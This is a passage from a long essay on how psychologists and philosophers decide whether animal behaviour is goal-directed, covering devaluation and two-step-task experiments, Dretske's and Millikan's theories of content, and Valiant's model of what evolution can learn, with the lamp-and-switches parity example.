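In 1990 the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed two criteria for deciding whether an animal's action is directed at a goal. *GOALIATH*, a theory of goal-directed behaviour, summarises the belief criterion as requiring evidence that the animal knows what its behaviour leads to, and the desire criterion as requiring evidence that it wants that result. If an action meets both criteria, the animal should change its behaviour when the action stops producing the result or when the animal no longer wants it.

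In 1986 Wayne Hershberger ran a test on hungry chicks that bears on the belief criterion. He gave them a food bowl that moved away twice as fast as they ran towards it, and came closer if they walked away from it. The chicks kept chasing the bowl. Their running looked purposeful, but it did not seem to depend on whether it brought them closer to the food.

One could still argue that the chicks understood how the bowl moved but believed it would soon stop. In a 1995 reply to critics, Heyes and Dickinson accepted that nobody can test a claim about one belief in isolation, because changing the background assumptions can always make the claim fit the evidence. They wrote that they had stressed the practical value of their criteria, not their logical force.

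### Rats in an empty maze

In 1930 the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik reported an experiment that separated what rats knew from what they did. Hungry rats ran once a day through a maze with 14 T-shaped junctions. One group always found food at the end, another never did, and a third found it only from day 11 onwards. Tufts University's *Discovery of the Learning/Performance distinction* includes a graph of the three groups over 22 days.

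After only one meal in the maze, the third group did as well on day 12 as the rats that had found food every day, according to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*. Tolman and Honzik concluded that these rats had learned the layout while wandering unfed, but had no reason to use this knowledge until there was food at the end. Psychologists call this latent learning.

The change is hard to explain as a habit because it happened so quickly. In the simplest kind of model-free learning, the first meal would strengthen only the last turn before the food, and later runs would strengthen the earlier turns one at a time, working backward from the food. A learner that credited every recent turn would improve faster, but it would also credit the wrong turns made on day 11.

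The experiment has weaknesses. Two of the groups came from one study and the third from another. The unfed rats may also have had a small reward each day when someone took them out of the maze, and they could have learned some of the turns from that reward. But such learning should have shown in their earlier runs too, and it does not explain why they improved so much after one meal.

### When a food goes bad

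Dickinson and Christopher Adams tested the desire criterion in 1981. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. Then, with no lever available, they let the rats eat the pellets and injected the rats with lithium chloride, which makes them ill. After several such pairings, the rats ate fewer pellets than a comparison group that had received the pellets and injections at separate times. The experimenters then gave the rats the lever again, but pressing it now produced nothing.

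Withholding the pellets was essential because rats that still received them could have learned by trial and error to press the lever less. Without the pellets, a model-free learner had no reason to treat the lever differently from before, since pressing it had never led to illness. The rats that had come to dislike the pellets still pressed less. They had learned separately that the lever brought pellets and that the pellets made them ill, and they acted on the two facts together.

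But a rat that has been ill might press a lever less just because it has become less active. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes a design that controls for this. The rat learns to press two levers, each for a different flavour of pellet, and the experimenter then makes one flavour unappealing. A less active rat would press both levers less, whereas a rat that predicts the results of its actions will favour the lever for the flavour it still likes.

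Rats lose this sensitivity with practice. Adams reported in 1982 that rats pressed less for a spoiled food if they had earned it about 100 times, but kept pressing if they had earned it 500 times. Many researchers interpret this as a shift from model-based to model-free control. An observer who saw only the training could not notice the shift, because pressing a lever to get pellets looks much the same as pressing it out of habit.

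Dickinson suggested that the change occurs partly because a rat pressing fast and constantly no longer experiences what happens when it doesn't press, so it loses track of what its pressing causes. An experiment with young children by Klossek and colleagues (2011) fits this idea. Some children could choose between two actions that played different video clips, while others had only one action available at a time. All the children then watched one clip until they tired of it. Those who had been able to choose preferred the action that played the other clip. The rest used both actions equally, even though they had performed the actions as often in training as the first group had.

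A rat can pass the devaluation test without imagining the future step by step. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* describes the successor representation, a running summary of what tends to follow from each situation or action. A learner that combines this summary with the current value of each result will also press less for a food that has made it ill. But the summary leaves out the steps in between. If an experimenter blocks a passage near the end of a maze, the simplest learner of this kind may have to run the whole route again before it stops choosing the turn that leads there. The summary is still an internal model, since it predicts what actions lead to, but a learner using it can adjust to fewer kinds of change than one using a map.

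### A choice in two steps

A devaluation experiment yields only a few useful observations of each animal. In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011), Daw, Gershman and colleagues used a task that can provide evidence on every round. Seventeen people played 201 rounds each. They first chose between two Tibetan characters, and their choice led to one of two coloured screens, say green or blue. One character led to green 70% of the time and blue 30%, and the other did the reverse. On each screen, people then chose between two more options, whose chances of paying money drifted slowly throughout the game.

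Suppose someone picks the character that usually leads to green, lands on blue instead, and wins. Model-free learning makes this person more likely to pick the same character again, because that choice was followed by a win. Someone with a model of the task will see that blue is now more attractive and that the other character is more likely to lead there. If both screens seemed to offer a 0.5 chance of winning before this round, and the win raises the estimate for blue to 0.6, the first character is now worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53. The other is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57, so someone using the model should switch.

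People used both model-free and model-based learning. Winning made 14 of the 17 more likely to repeat their first choice. For 10, the effect of winning depended on whether that choice had led to its usual screen, and 7 people showed both patterns. When Daw and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two strategies to each person's choices, the median weights were 61% for model-free and 39% for model-based learning.

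The researchers also scanned people's brains as they played. They expected activity in the ventral striatum, which responds when rewards are better or worse than predicted, to reflect only model-free learning. Instead, it reflected both model-free and model-based learning, in proportions that matched people's choices. The brain may therefore not fully separate the two kinds of learning.

### Habits that look like plans

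Akam and colleagues showed in 2015 that a learner can make a planner's choices in this task without planning. The learner chooses according to where it last won or lost, using a rule that, like the birds' inborn snow rule, involves no prediction. After a win on green, it picks the character that usually leads to green, and after a win on blue, it picks the other character. After a loss on either color, it does the opposite.

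| Previous round | Simple model-free learner | Planner | Learner that uses the last win as a signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, win | Repeats | Repeats | Repeats |
| Unusual screen, win | Repeats | Switches | Switches |
| Usual screen, loss | Switches | Switches | Switches |
| Unusual screen, loss | Switches | Repeats | Repeats |

The table shows what each learner tends to do with its first choice. In simulations, the signal rule closely resembled planning in a simplified version of the task suited to animals. It resembled planning only weakly in the original version, where the place of the last win gives little information about which character is better.

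An experimenter can tell this learner from a planner by checking whether earlier rounds affect its choices. Only the last round affects this learner's choices, while a planner builds up its estimates over many rounds. But Akam and colleagues simulated another learner that is harder to detect. It keeps a running estimate of which screen is currently better and has a fixed response for each possibility, without working out where its choice will lead. Its choices looked like a planner's even over many rounds, and it won about as often. An experimenter would need a detailed statistical comparison to tell the two apart.

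People also have little to gain from planning in the original task. A simulated planner won 55.7% of the time and a simple model-free learner 55.8%, while random choices won half the time. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* reports further simulations in which planning brought no advantage. A failure to plan in such a task is therefore weak evidence that someone can't plan. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* (2025) used a variant for people with damage to the front of the brain, and found no sign of model-based planning in either the patients or healthy people. However, Akam and colleagues accept that there is strong evidence of planning in people who were told beforehand how the task works.

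Mice can't get such instructions, so they have to learn the task from experience. In *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection*, Akam, Rodrigues-Vaz and colleagues (2021) gave them a version in which a mouse poked its nose into a top or bottom hole, which lit up a hole on the left or right where it might get water. The top hole might lead to the left side 80% of the time for a while, and then to the right side 80% of the time. The chances of water on each side also changed. A fixed rule such as "after water on the left, choose the top" therefore works in some periods and fails in others, but a mouse that keeps track of where each hole leads can still plan.

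Seventeen mice completed 230,237 rounds. By the end of periods when one choice was better, they chose it 68% of the time. They adjusted somewhat faster to changes in the links between the holes than to changes in the chances of water. They were also more likely to repeat a choice that had led to its usual side, whether or not they got water there. A simulated planner does this because the usual result supports its current estimate of the links, while a simulated model-free learner hardly does it at all. But in the original task, the effect of a reward on a planner's next choice depended on how the planner had reached it, and the mice did not show this pattern from one round to the next. The statistical model that best fit their behavior combined both kinds of learning with some forgetting and a tendency to repeat old choices.

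The researchers also examined the mice's brains. Cells in the anterior cingulate cortex, an area towards the front of the brain, carried predictions of both which side a choice would lead to and whether it would turn out well. When the researchers used light to interfere with this area, the mice relied less on where their earlier choices had led, but rewards still made them repeat a choice. This is stronger evidence than their behaviour alone that the mice were using a model. The same kind of evidence would expose Block's machine, because anyone who opened it would find a list.

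Mice may track which option is currently better. *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning* (2025) describes mice earning rewards in a task where what worked changed from one block of trials to the next. Their choices fitted a model that uses Bayes' theorem to infer the current state of the task, and adding ordinary learning from reward did not improve the fit. The mice had about ten days of easier training before the main recordings, so they may have started with simple habits and learned to make these inferences later. The experiment did not test whether the mice planned, but it suggests that they can adjust quickly by working out which situation they are in.

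### If actions had different effects

The artificial intelligence paper *Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) gives a general form of the idea behind many of these tests. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A person who pushes a door to open it is an agent, because they would pull if pulling opened it. A falling rock is not an agent, because it would fall the same way whatever happened when it landed.

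The definition is similar to the belief criterion but weaker. If Thorndike had rebuilt his puzzle box so that the bar did nothing and a loop of string opened the door, a cat would have kept pressing the bar for a while, then learned by trial and error to pull the string. Its policy would have changed because its actions had different effects, even if it never understood the box. Model-free learners therefore meet the definition, so meeting it does not show that an animal acts on understanding.

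It also seems to include evolving populations. If the valley's birds vary enough, their inherited snow rule will change over the generations after people build the dam. The population will then have changed its policy because nesting uphill no longer has the same effect, even though no individual bird has changed its mind. The philosopher Fred Dretske would deny that any of the birds had its own reason for following the rule.

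One response is to accept that, under this rule, the population is an agent and its members are not. Another is to count only changes within an individual's lifetime. That would exclude the population, but the restriction seems invented just to do that. It would also raise awkward questions about a thermostat, which never changes its own settings but which its designer would have wired differently if heaters cooled rooms.

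The devaluation test is more useful because it depends on when the behaviour changes. Adams and Dickinson's rats pressed the lever less before any press had brought them a pellet they disliked. They could do this because they combined what they had learned about the lever with what they had learned, at a different time, about the illness. Except by accident, selection can't make a behaviour rarer until some animals that perform it have done worse than those that don't. The birds' rule will change only after a number of them have climbed the hill in a snowy spring and raised fewer young there.

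## Can inherited behaviour be acting for a reason, or must it be learned?

The birds with the inborn snow rule nest uphill because their ancestors raised more young that way. This explains why the valley is full of such birds, but it may not give any one bird a reason to climb the hill. Dretske thought it did not. He argued in his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior* that an animal acts for a reason of its own only if it has learned the behaviour.

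### Dretske's argument

Dretske's example of inherited behaviour was a moth escaping from a bat. Many moths have ears that pick up the high-pitched calls bats use to hunt in the dark. Kenneth Roeder and Asher Treat watched 402 encounters between moths and bats under floodlights, and Time magazine reported that one of the most common reactions was a steep dive into the grass. The bat's call causes activity in the moth's ear, and this activity makes the moth dive. Dretske asked whether the moth dives because the activity indicates a bat.

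In his sense, one thing indicates another if, under local conditions, the first never occurs without the second and this is no coincidence. A ringing doorbell indicates that a person is at the door. But if squirrels began to press doorbells because people had started making them out of nuts, a ring would no longer indicate a person.

A signal can carry information that plays no part in what the signal causes. When a soprano's high note shatters a glass, the meaning of her words makes no difference. Dretske therefore needed to explain when the information in an inner state does affect behaviour.

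Dretske's answer relies on a distinction between two kinds of cause. Pressing a doorbell makes it ring, but an electrician's work explains why the button rings a bell instead of turning on a light. Dretske called the press a triggering cause and the electrician's work a structuring cause. He thought reasons are structuring causes, because they explain why an inner state leads to one movement and not another.

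Learning can provide a cause of this kind. Suppose a young jay eats an orange butterfly and is sick. The sight of orange wings used to make it peck, but now makes it turn away. Its brain changed because the visual state produced by orange wings had occurred when a poisonous butterfly was there. What the state indicated therefore helps to explain why it now makes the jay turn away. The state has also acquired the function of indicating poisonous butterflies, so it can be wrong, as when the jay turns away from a harmless orange butterfly.

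The moth never went through such a change. Its genes built the connection between ear and wings before it had met a bat, and they would have built the same connection even if every bat had already died. Dretske concluded that what the ear's activity indicates explains why moths with that connection left more offspring than others, but not why this moth dives.

The philosopher Elliott Sober used the example of a classroom to make a similar point in 1984. If a school admits only children who can read at a certain level, the rule explains why everyone in the room can read, but not why Sam can, because that depends on how Sam learned.

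Roeder and Treat calculated that for every 100 moths that took evasive action and survived, 60 of those that didn't react would survive. If this difference is inherited, half the moths are evasive at the start, and each moth meets one bat before it breeds, the evasive moths' share will rise to 62.5% in the first generation. It will reach about 74% and 82% in the next two, although no individual moth changes its behaviour.

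Dretske did not deny that the activity in the moth's ear could represent something. In 1986 he held that only an animal capable of learning can have states with definite content, meaning that there is a definite answer to what they represent. By 1988, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains, he required learning only for content that can explain behaviour.

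### Does selection explain an individual's traits?

Dretske's argument assumes that selection explains what a population is like, but not what its members are like. Helgeson (2015) carefully states Sober's case for this in *There Is No Asymmetry of Identity Assumptions in the Debate over Selection*. Sober asks why a particular moth has ears rather than lacking them. He thinks selection can't explain this, because if selection had acted differently enough to produce earless moths, other moths would have survived and mated, and this moth would never have existed.

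The philosopher Karen Neander objected that selection also affects which traits can arise. Suppose an ear needs two mutations, each of which occurs once in a million births. If only ten moths in each generation carry the first, a moth with both will appear about once in 100,000 generations. But if the first mutation is slightly useful and spreads to a million moths, a moth with both will appear about once a generation. Selection for the first mutation therefore helps to produce moths with both.

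*Individualism and Evolutionary Psychology* agrees with Sober, on the grounds that mutation typically causes each change and selection only makes it persist. Sober can also accept Neander's calculation, which explains why there are moths with both mutations. But if the first mutation had not spread, those particular moths would probably not have been born.

This reply depends on what counts as the same moth. Such questions are usually easy to answer. A runner who says "If I had trained harder, I might have finished" is clearly talking about one person, because we can trace the runner back to before the training began. But we can't trace a moth back to before its parents mated. If its mother had mated with an earless male instead, it is unclear whether her offspring would have been this moth without ears or a different moth.

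Sober's defenders generally assume that nobody could have had different parents. Helgeson points out that the critics who treat this as a weakness need an assumption too. To contradict Sober, they must explain what would make the earless offspring the same moth, and none had worked out a rule for this. Helgeson suggests that the two sides may not really disagree, because many critics seem to be asking why a moth has ears, not why it has ears rather than that same moth lacking them.

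In *The negative view of natural selection*, Birch (2012) argues that Sober's case relies on a faulty test of what is relevant to an explanation. Birch observes that an account of how a moth developed from an egg seems to leave out why it is so well adapted to its environment. This complaint is reasonable, because someone who asks why a moth's ears are so good at detecting bats is probably not asking about an earless version of the same moth.

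Dretske's contrast between learning and selection holds if we ask Sober's question. The jay existed before it learned to avoid orange butterflies, so we can say that the same jay would have gone on pecking them if it had never been sick. We can't make such a simple comparison for the moth. But it is hard to see why having a reason should depend on this. If philosophers agreed tomorrow that a moth could have had different parents, the comparison would become possible, but nothing about how the moth hears or dives would have changed.

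In a debate about consciousness, Dretske argued that natural selection can create new features, just as artificial selection can. Macpherson replies in *The Power of Natural Selection* that the comparison fails in crucial respects. Dretske could consistently hold that selection helps to create a feature in a species but doesn't explain why one particular animal has it.

### Reasons that come from ancestors

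The American philosopher Ruth Millikan thinks that selection can give inner states their content without any learning. Her theory starts from what she calls the proper function of an organ or instinct, which is, roughly, something its ancestors did that helped to spread the genes responsible for it. She uses the same definition for learned and reasoned behaviour, customs, words and tools.

Millikan works out what a state represents by looking at how the animal uses it and asking what had to be true when that use helped the animal's ancestors. Diving when they heard a bat's call helped moths when a bat was nearby, so the activity the call causes in a moth's ear represents a bat nearby. If a researcher plays a recorded call and the moth dives, the moth has made a mistake, although it has never learned anything about bats.

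*Teleosemantics* applies this method to monkeys' alarm calls. The monkeys run into trees when they hear one call, look up when they hear another and look down when they hear a third. These responses are appropriate when a leopard, an eagle or a snake, respectively, is nearby, so those are what the calls represent.

On theories of this kind, we may have to investigate an animal's past to find out what its states represent. *Evolutionary escalation* reports that hunting by bats drove selection for bat-detecting ears in moths, but *How the moth got its ears and other just-so stories* (2023) treats it as an open question whether such ears first evolved because of bats. If the ears originally had another use, a supporter of such a theory could say that only recent selection determines what the moth's states represent. Penguins' flippers, for example, evolved from wings but no longer have the function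 of flight.

The philosopher Paul Pietroski invented an animal called the kimu to show what he thinks is wrong with Millikan's approach. Kimu are colour-blind until a mutation enables some of them to see red, which they enjoy. Every morning these kimu climb the nearest hill to look at the sunrise or at red flowers. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for this reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the kimu's inner state represents that there are fewer snorf this way. But a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and it would walk into a group of them if someone planted a red flag there.

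Millikan accepts this result, because she thinks the property that causes a state can differ from the property it represents. Still, the story supports Dretske's point that the reason a behaviour spread among an animal's ancestors may have little to do with what guides the animal now. But it doesn't show that an animal has to learn what guides it, because the kimu are born with their liking for red.

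Dennett thought Dretske was wrong to draw a sharp line between inherited and learned content. Soon after a cuckoo hatches, it tries to push the other eggs out of the nest. There is a good reason for this, since it removes competitors for food, but the chick surely doesn't know that reason. A cold-blooded murderer knows exactly what he is doing and why. Dennett agreed that this is an enormous difference, but he saw it as one of degree, with many cases in between.

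Dennett also argued that if trial and error during an animal's life can give a state its content, trial and error over the history of a species can do the same. In correspondence with Dennett, Dretske maintained that beliefs and desires explain behaviour an animal has acquired during its life. But Dennett endorsed the philosopher Jerry Fodor's objection that an animal's training has no clear end point. There may be no clear answer to whether a jay has misidentified a butterfly or is still learning which ones to avoid.

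Dennett did not think that natural selection gives every brain state a precise content. He described an American drinks machine moved to Panama, where some local coins have the same size, weight and metal as an American quarter. If the new owner chooses the machine because it detects the local coins, an American quarter now counts as a fake, although nothing inside the machine has changed. Dennett thought that evolution can change the function of a brain state in a similar way. Where the evidence supports more than one account of that function, he thought no further fact would settle which was correct.

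Millikan (2021), in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, disagrees about this last point. She thinks the history of selection usually leaves little doubt about what a state represents. We may lack evidence about that history, but that does not make the history itself indefinite.

### Swampman

In 1987, the philosopher Donald Davidson raised a problem for historical theories by imagining a duplicate of himself. In the usual version, lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, particles form an exact physical copy of Davidson. This Swampman walks and talks just as Davidson would, and Davidson's friends cannot tell the difference. But he has no ancestors and has never learned anything.

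If content depends on a history of selection or learning, Swampman has no beliefs or desires when he first appears, and he means nothing by what he says. Many people find this absurd. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* describes an informal survey in which this was the most important reason why philosophers who favoured a scientific account of the mind rejected theories like Millikan's. Dretske might allow Swampman to acquire reasons later, as he learned. Similarly, he thought robots could come to have thoughts of their own through learning but could not have them when first created.

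If only present structure matters, Swampman can have beliefs immediately, though some would be false. He might, for instance, seem to remember a wedding he never attended. Whether an animal had inherited a state or learned it would then make no difference to whether that state was a belief. The moth and the jay could still differ in how many things they can do with the information they receive.

However, ignoring history makes it harder to say what counts as a mistake. Dretske imagined a storm in a junkyard that accidentally assembles a replica of his old car, except that its fuel gauge doesn't respond to the amount of fuel in the tank. He saw no basis for calling the gauge broken, tempting as that is, because nobody designed it to measure fuel and no earlier gauge of its kind did so. Someone who appeals only to Swampman's present structure must likewise explain what makes one of his responses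 a mistake rather than just something he does.

Dennett saw little point in worrying about cases like Swampman. He remarked that physicists who found something that attracted iron without the internal structure of a magnet would have more important things to worry about than what to call it. Millikan adds that if something has behaved rationally only by accident, we have no grounds for expecting it to continue. This justifies doubt about a stranger who emerges from a swamp, but anyone who knew that Swampman was an exact copy of Davidson could predict his behaviour as well as they could predict Davidson's.

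Some defenders of historical theories compare thoughts to water. A liquid that looked and tasted like water but had a different chemical composition would not be water. They argue that, similarly, something that resembled a belief but had no suitable history might not be a belief. The comparison shows that appearances can mislead, but it doesn't show that history is as essential to beliefs as chemical composition is to water.

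### An animal that can navigate from birth

Some ocean bacteria inherit a very simple navigation system. They contain tiny magnets that align with magnetic north, which leads the bacteria down into mud with little oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria may follow it upwards and die. Dretske noticed that it is unclear whether the bacteria have made a mistake. The magnets have failed if their function is to indicate mud with little oxygen, but they have worked perfectly if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field.

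A harder case would be an animal born able to navigate flexibly. It might hatch with something like the desert ant's running tally of its distance and direction from the nest. On its first trip, it would use the tally to run home when frightened, and if a branch blocked its way, it would go around and correct its course. When hungry but not frightened, it would use the same tally to avoid straying too far.

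Dretske's argument seems to give the same answer for this animal as for the moth. The tally contains new information about today's trip, but the animal inherited, rather than learned, the connections that turn the tally into a run home. The tally's current value therefore only triggers the run, and what the tally indicates has not shaped those connections during the animal's life. After a few weeks, experience may have changed how the animal uses the tally. On Dretske's view, the animal could then start to act for reasons of its own, even if an observer saw no change in how it got home.

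Millikan's theory can explain how an inherited system represents something new. An octopus has inherited mechanisms that change its skin to match its surroundings. On a new piece of seabed, they may produce a pattern that no octopus has ever had. Millikan holds that the pattern still has the function of hiding the octopus in that place, and that it derives this function from the function of the mechanisms. Similarly, the tally can represent that the nest is 40 metres to the south-west, even if none of the animal's ancestors was ever at that spot.

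Millikan does not think every useful inherited response is rational. A tortoise that pulls its head into its shell is using one of a small number of tricks that work in most situations. Rational behaviour is more flexible, because the animal can respond usefully in different ways to the same immediate surroundings, depending on the wider situation. By this standard, the young navigator is closer to being rational than the moth is. The same fright may make it run north today and east tomorrow, depending on where it has been. Dennett could agree, and add that the more ways the animal can use what the tally represents, the more fully the reason for running home belongs to it.

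Millikan's view fits this case better than Dretske's. If someone moves the animal ten metres east without affecting its tally, it will run to a point ten metres east of the nest. We would naturally say that it missed the nest because it was wrong about where it was, and we can say this without knowing whether it had practised using the tally. Dretske can still say that learning would further explain why the animal uses the tally as it does. But an animal can act on a model without having built it or learned how to use it.

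### Could an observation settle it?

Researchers could raise such an animal alone to find out whether it needs practice, and test whether it changes its behaviour when a route no longer leads to something it wants. But suppose that two animals have identical nervous systems at noon, one through inheritance and the other through learning. From then on, they would respond in the same way to the same experiments. Dretske would say that at noon only the one that learned can run home for a reason of its own. No experiment could prove him wrong, because he can agree with everyone else about what each animal will do.

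The dispute is about whether a reason must have shaped the behaviour during the animal's own life or only has to guide it now. Helgeson describes the argument between Sober and his critics as conceptual rather than empirical, and this dispute seems to be too. Evidence can still matter indirectly, because a theory of content should be useful to the sciences that study animals. For example, frogs snap at anything small, dark and moving, and Millikan says that the visual state behind this represents food. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an objection from Neander and Peter Schulte based on mainstream theories in vision research. According to these theories, the brain represents visible features, such as size and movement, before invisible ones, such as whether something is nutritious. If they are correct, Millikan may be wrong about what the frog's state represents, but that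 would not show that the frog has to learn to catch flies before it can have a reason for catching them.

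## Can selection reach every behaviour that a reasoning learner can?

In principle, selection could let one animal inherit the same nervous system that another develops by learning. A long enough genome can specify any fixed policy that a brain can carry out, and some series of mutations leads from any genome to any other. The difficulty is the number of lives selection would need.

Suppose an animal chooses between two actions based on 20 signs, each either present or absent. The signs have 1,048,576 possible combinations. A policy specifies an action for each combination, so the number of possible policies has more than 315,000 digits. No population could try more than a tiny fraction of them. Selection can find a good policy only if partly right policies do better than wrong ones, so that a lineage can improve step by step.

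### Valiant's model

In *Evolvability*, Valiant (2009) tried to work out which behaviours can evolve in realistic population sizes and periods of time. In his model, an organism has a rule for responding to n yes-or-no conditions, and every combination of conditions has a best response. The organism gains a point each time its rule gives the best response and loses a point otherwise. A rule's performance is its average score, which is 1 if it is always right, −1 if it is always wrong and 0 if it does no better than tossing a coin.

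In each generation, mutation produces a limited number of variants of the current rule, and each variant is tested on a sample of experiences. If any variants outperform the current rule by more than a set margin, one of them replaces it. If none do, a variant that performs about equally well may replace it, so the rule can also drift.

Valiant calls a class of rules evolvable if this process can start from any rule and come as close as required to the best one, with the population size and the number of generations growing no faster than a power of n. Going from 20 conditions to 40 multiplies a population that grows as n² by four, and one that grows as 2ⁿ by about a million.

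The important restriction is that selection responds only to total performance, which doesn't show which decision was to blame for a failure. But a learner can remember the conditions and the outcome on each occasion.

Any class of rules that can evolve in this model can also be learned, because a learner can imitate the process by scoring variants on its own experiences and keeping a winner. Feldman and Valiant say this suggests that evolution is "nothing other than a constrained form of computational learning". But a learner can also find some rules that selection cannot reach.

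### A lamp with 20 switches

In a hypothetical task, an organism sees a panel of 20 switches and has to predict whether a lamp is lit. Some of the switches are live and the others are dummies. The switches are in random positions each time the organism sees them. Its rule is a list of the switches it treats as live.

The lamp could work in either of two ways. A series lamp is lit only when every live switch is up, a rule called a monotone conjunction. In a staircase lamp, flipping any live switch turns the light on if it was off and off if it was on. This lamp is lit whenever an odd number of live switches are up, a rule called a parity function.

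If switches A, B and C are live and D is a dummy, different rules perform as follows:

| Switches in the organism's rule | Performance with a series lamp | Performance with a staircase lamp |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.75 | 0 |
| A | 0.25 | 0 |
| A, B | 0.75 | 0 |
| A, B, C | 1 | 1 |
| A, B, C, D | 0.875 | 0 |

With a series lamp, each mutation that adds a live switch improves the score. An organism with an empty list predicts that the lamp is always lit, so it is wrong seven times out of eight. Adding even the dummy D to an empty list helps, because the organism then predicts darkness half the time and is wrong only half the time. Once A, B and C are all on the list, removing D improves the score. Valiant proves that monotone conjunctions are evolvable when the inputs are random like this, and that the number of generations grows only slightly faster than the number of switches.

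With a staircase lamp, every wrong rule scores zero on average. If an organism's rule contains A and B but not C, its prediction is wrong whenever C is up, which is half the time. A rule with several switches wrong fails whenever an odd number of those switches are up, which is also half the time. A rule with one mistake therefore does no better than a rule with twenty. A wrong rule may score above zero for a while by luck, but this gives the population no information about which switches are live.

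There are 1,048,576 possible lists, including the empty one. A population that tried them in random order without repeating any would need about 524,000 attempts on average. Bacteria could make that many attempts, since a small flask holds far more cells than that. But 40 switches allow about a trillion lists, and 100 switches allow about 10³⁰, which is roughly the number of bacteria on Earth.

A learner can find the live switches by algebra. Take a panel with only three switches, and let a, b and c each be 1 for a live switch and 0 for a dummy. Only odd and even matter here, so 1 + 1 = 0. Suppose the learner makes these observations:

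- A and B are up and the lamp is lit, so a + b = 1.
- B and C are up and the lamp is dark, so b + c = 0.
- All three are up and the lamp is lit, so a + b + c = 1.

Comparing the first and last equations shows that c = 0. The second then gives b = 0, and the first gives a = 1, so only A is live.

The same method works for 20 switches. A learner who can flip them one at a time needs only 20 observations. If the positions are random, the learner needs between 21 and 22 observations on average before the equations have a single solution.

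The learner succeeds here because it keeps the details of each occasion and combines them. If it received only a total score for each list it tried, it would have to search as blindly as the population does. Someone could also solve the equations mechanically, without knowing what electricity is.

The learner needs to suspect that the lamp follows a parity rule, and 22 observations are too few to establish this. But the learner can check by using its solution to predict the next ten observations. If the lamp followed an unrelated rule, all ten predictions would be correct only about once in a thousand times.

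Valiant accepts that parity functions may look biologically unnatural, and replies that his theory predicts this, because evolution can't depend on rules it can't find. That is reasonable, but it also means we can't infer from the absence of such rules in nature how often organisms would have benefited from one. People certainly meet similar problems, such as a combination lock, which stays shut whether one digit is wrong or all of them are.

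### How far the limit extends

In 2008 the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman proved that Valiant's model is equivalent to learning from correlational statistical queries. This kind of learner can only propose a rule and receive an estimate of how well the rule's predictions match the truth overall. It has no access to individual cases.

With the series lamp, the learner could ask 20 such questions, each about a rule that contains just one switch. The answer would be about 0.25 for A, B or C and zero for any dummy, so the learner would know which switches were live. Feldman's result means that any rule that can be learned in this way can also evolve. But Feldman could define whatever kinds of mutation the proof needed, and real DNA may not produce those kinds. With the staircase lamp, the answer to every such question would be zero, unless the learner happened to ask about the right list.

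What selection can reach also depends on the situations organisms meet. Kanade (2011) reports in *Computational Bottlenecks for Evolvability* that Feldman later showed that even conjunctions can't be guaranteed to evolve if the switches may follow any pattern instead of being random. More can evolve if fitness distinguishes near misses from bad mistakes. Selection can then reach everything learnable from general statistical queries, which can ask for any average over many cases, but this still excludes parity.

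Kanade proves that computation can be an obstacle too. In his artificial task, selection can easily discover a set of worked examples, one piece at a time, but the organism then needs the rule behind them. Selection succeeds with a moderate population and number of generations if the process that produces mutations can do unlimited calculation. With realistic computing power, selection fails, under the standard assumption that some small circuits are too hard to learn from examples. A reasoning learner faces the same obstacle, since it would have to do the same calculation.

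In 2011, Kanade added sexual recombination to Valiant's model. Mixing the genes of different organisms lets a population work on many parts of a problem at once. This greatly reduces the number of generations needed to evolve some kinds of rule, but it requires a larger population. Recombination doesn't help with parity, because a partly correct parity rule gives no advantage and so selection has no good parts to combine.

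The learner can also easily lose its advantage with parity if some observations are wrong. Suppose one in ten is wrong, perhaps because the lamp flickers. The learner solves the equations by adding observations together, so their errors build up. An equation that combines 20 observations is right only 50.6% of the time, which is barely better than guessing.

Computer scientists call this problem learning parity with noise, and it is hard enough that cryptographers have based security systems on it. Kothari, Lin and Manohar (2026) explain in *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* that trying every list takes 2ⁿ steps. An algorithm from 2003 reduces the exponent from n to something proportional to n / log n by finding small groups of observations that together isolate a single switch. Nobody had found a fundamentally faster algorithm in more than 20 years.

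With only 20 switches, the learner could still record 100 observations and compare all 1,048,576 lists with them. The right list would match about 90 observations, and most wrong lists would match about 50. This is nearly the same exhaustive search the population would need, except that the learner can reject a bad list by calculation, without an organism dying.

Gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, may or may not be subject to this limit. A computer works out how small changes to the network's connections would affect its errors, then adjusts the connections to reduce those errors. It usually averages over a batch of examples before each adjustment, which hides the individual cases much as a total score does.

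*On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) shows that gradient descent can always do whatever statistical queries can. Whether it can do more depends on the size of the batches and the precision of the calculations. If the computer rounds to the nearest thousandth, batches of fewer than 125 examples preserve enough detail for a suitable network to imitate any method of learning from examples, including solving the equations for the lamp. With many millions of examples per batch, the network can do no more than statistical queries can. The proofs use specially designed networks, so an ordinary network may not learn parity even with small batches.

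### Building up in stages

Selection could produce organisms that predict even a 20-switch staircase lamp if the population faced easier tasks first. Suppose all 20 switches are live, and the organisms first benefit from predicting a lamp that depends on only two of them. There are 190 possible pairs to try. The next lamp depends on the first lamp and one more switch, which gives 18 possibilities, and so on until all the switches are included. If each new rule builds on the previous one, the population has to try fewer than 400 candidates in total.

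Valiant calls this "evolvable target pursuit". He thinks it can build circuits of any complexity, provided that each layer is useful on its own when it evolves. It would also help to explain why living things contain so many small parts with separate jobs. A teacher who understands the final lamp can choose smaller ones as preparation, but a population faces whatever tasks its environment happens to present, and nothing arranges them in a helpful order.

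### The bacteria that came to eat citrate

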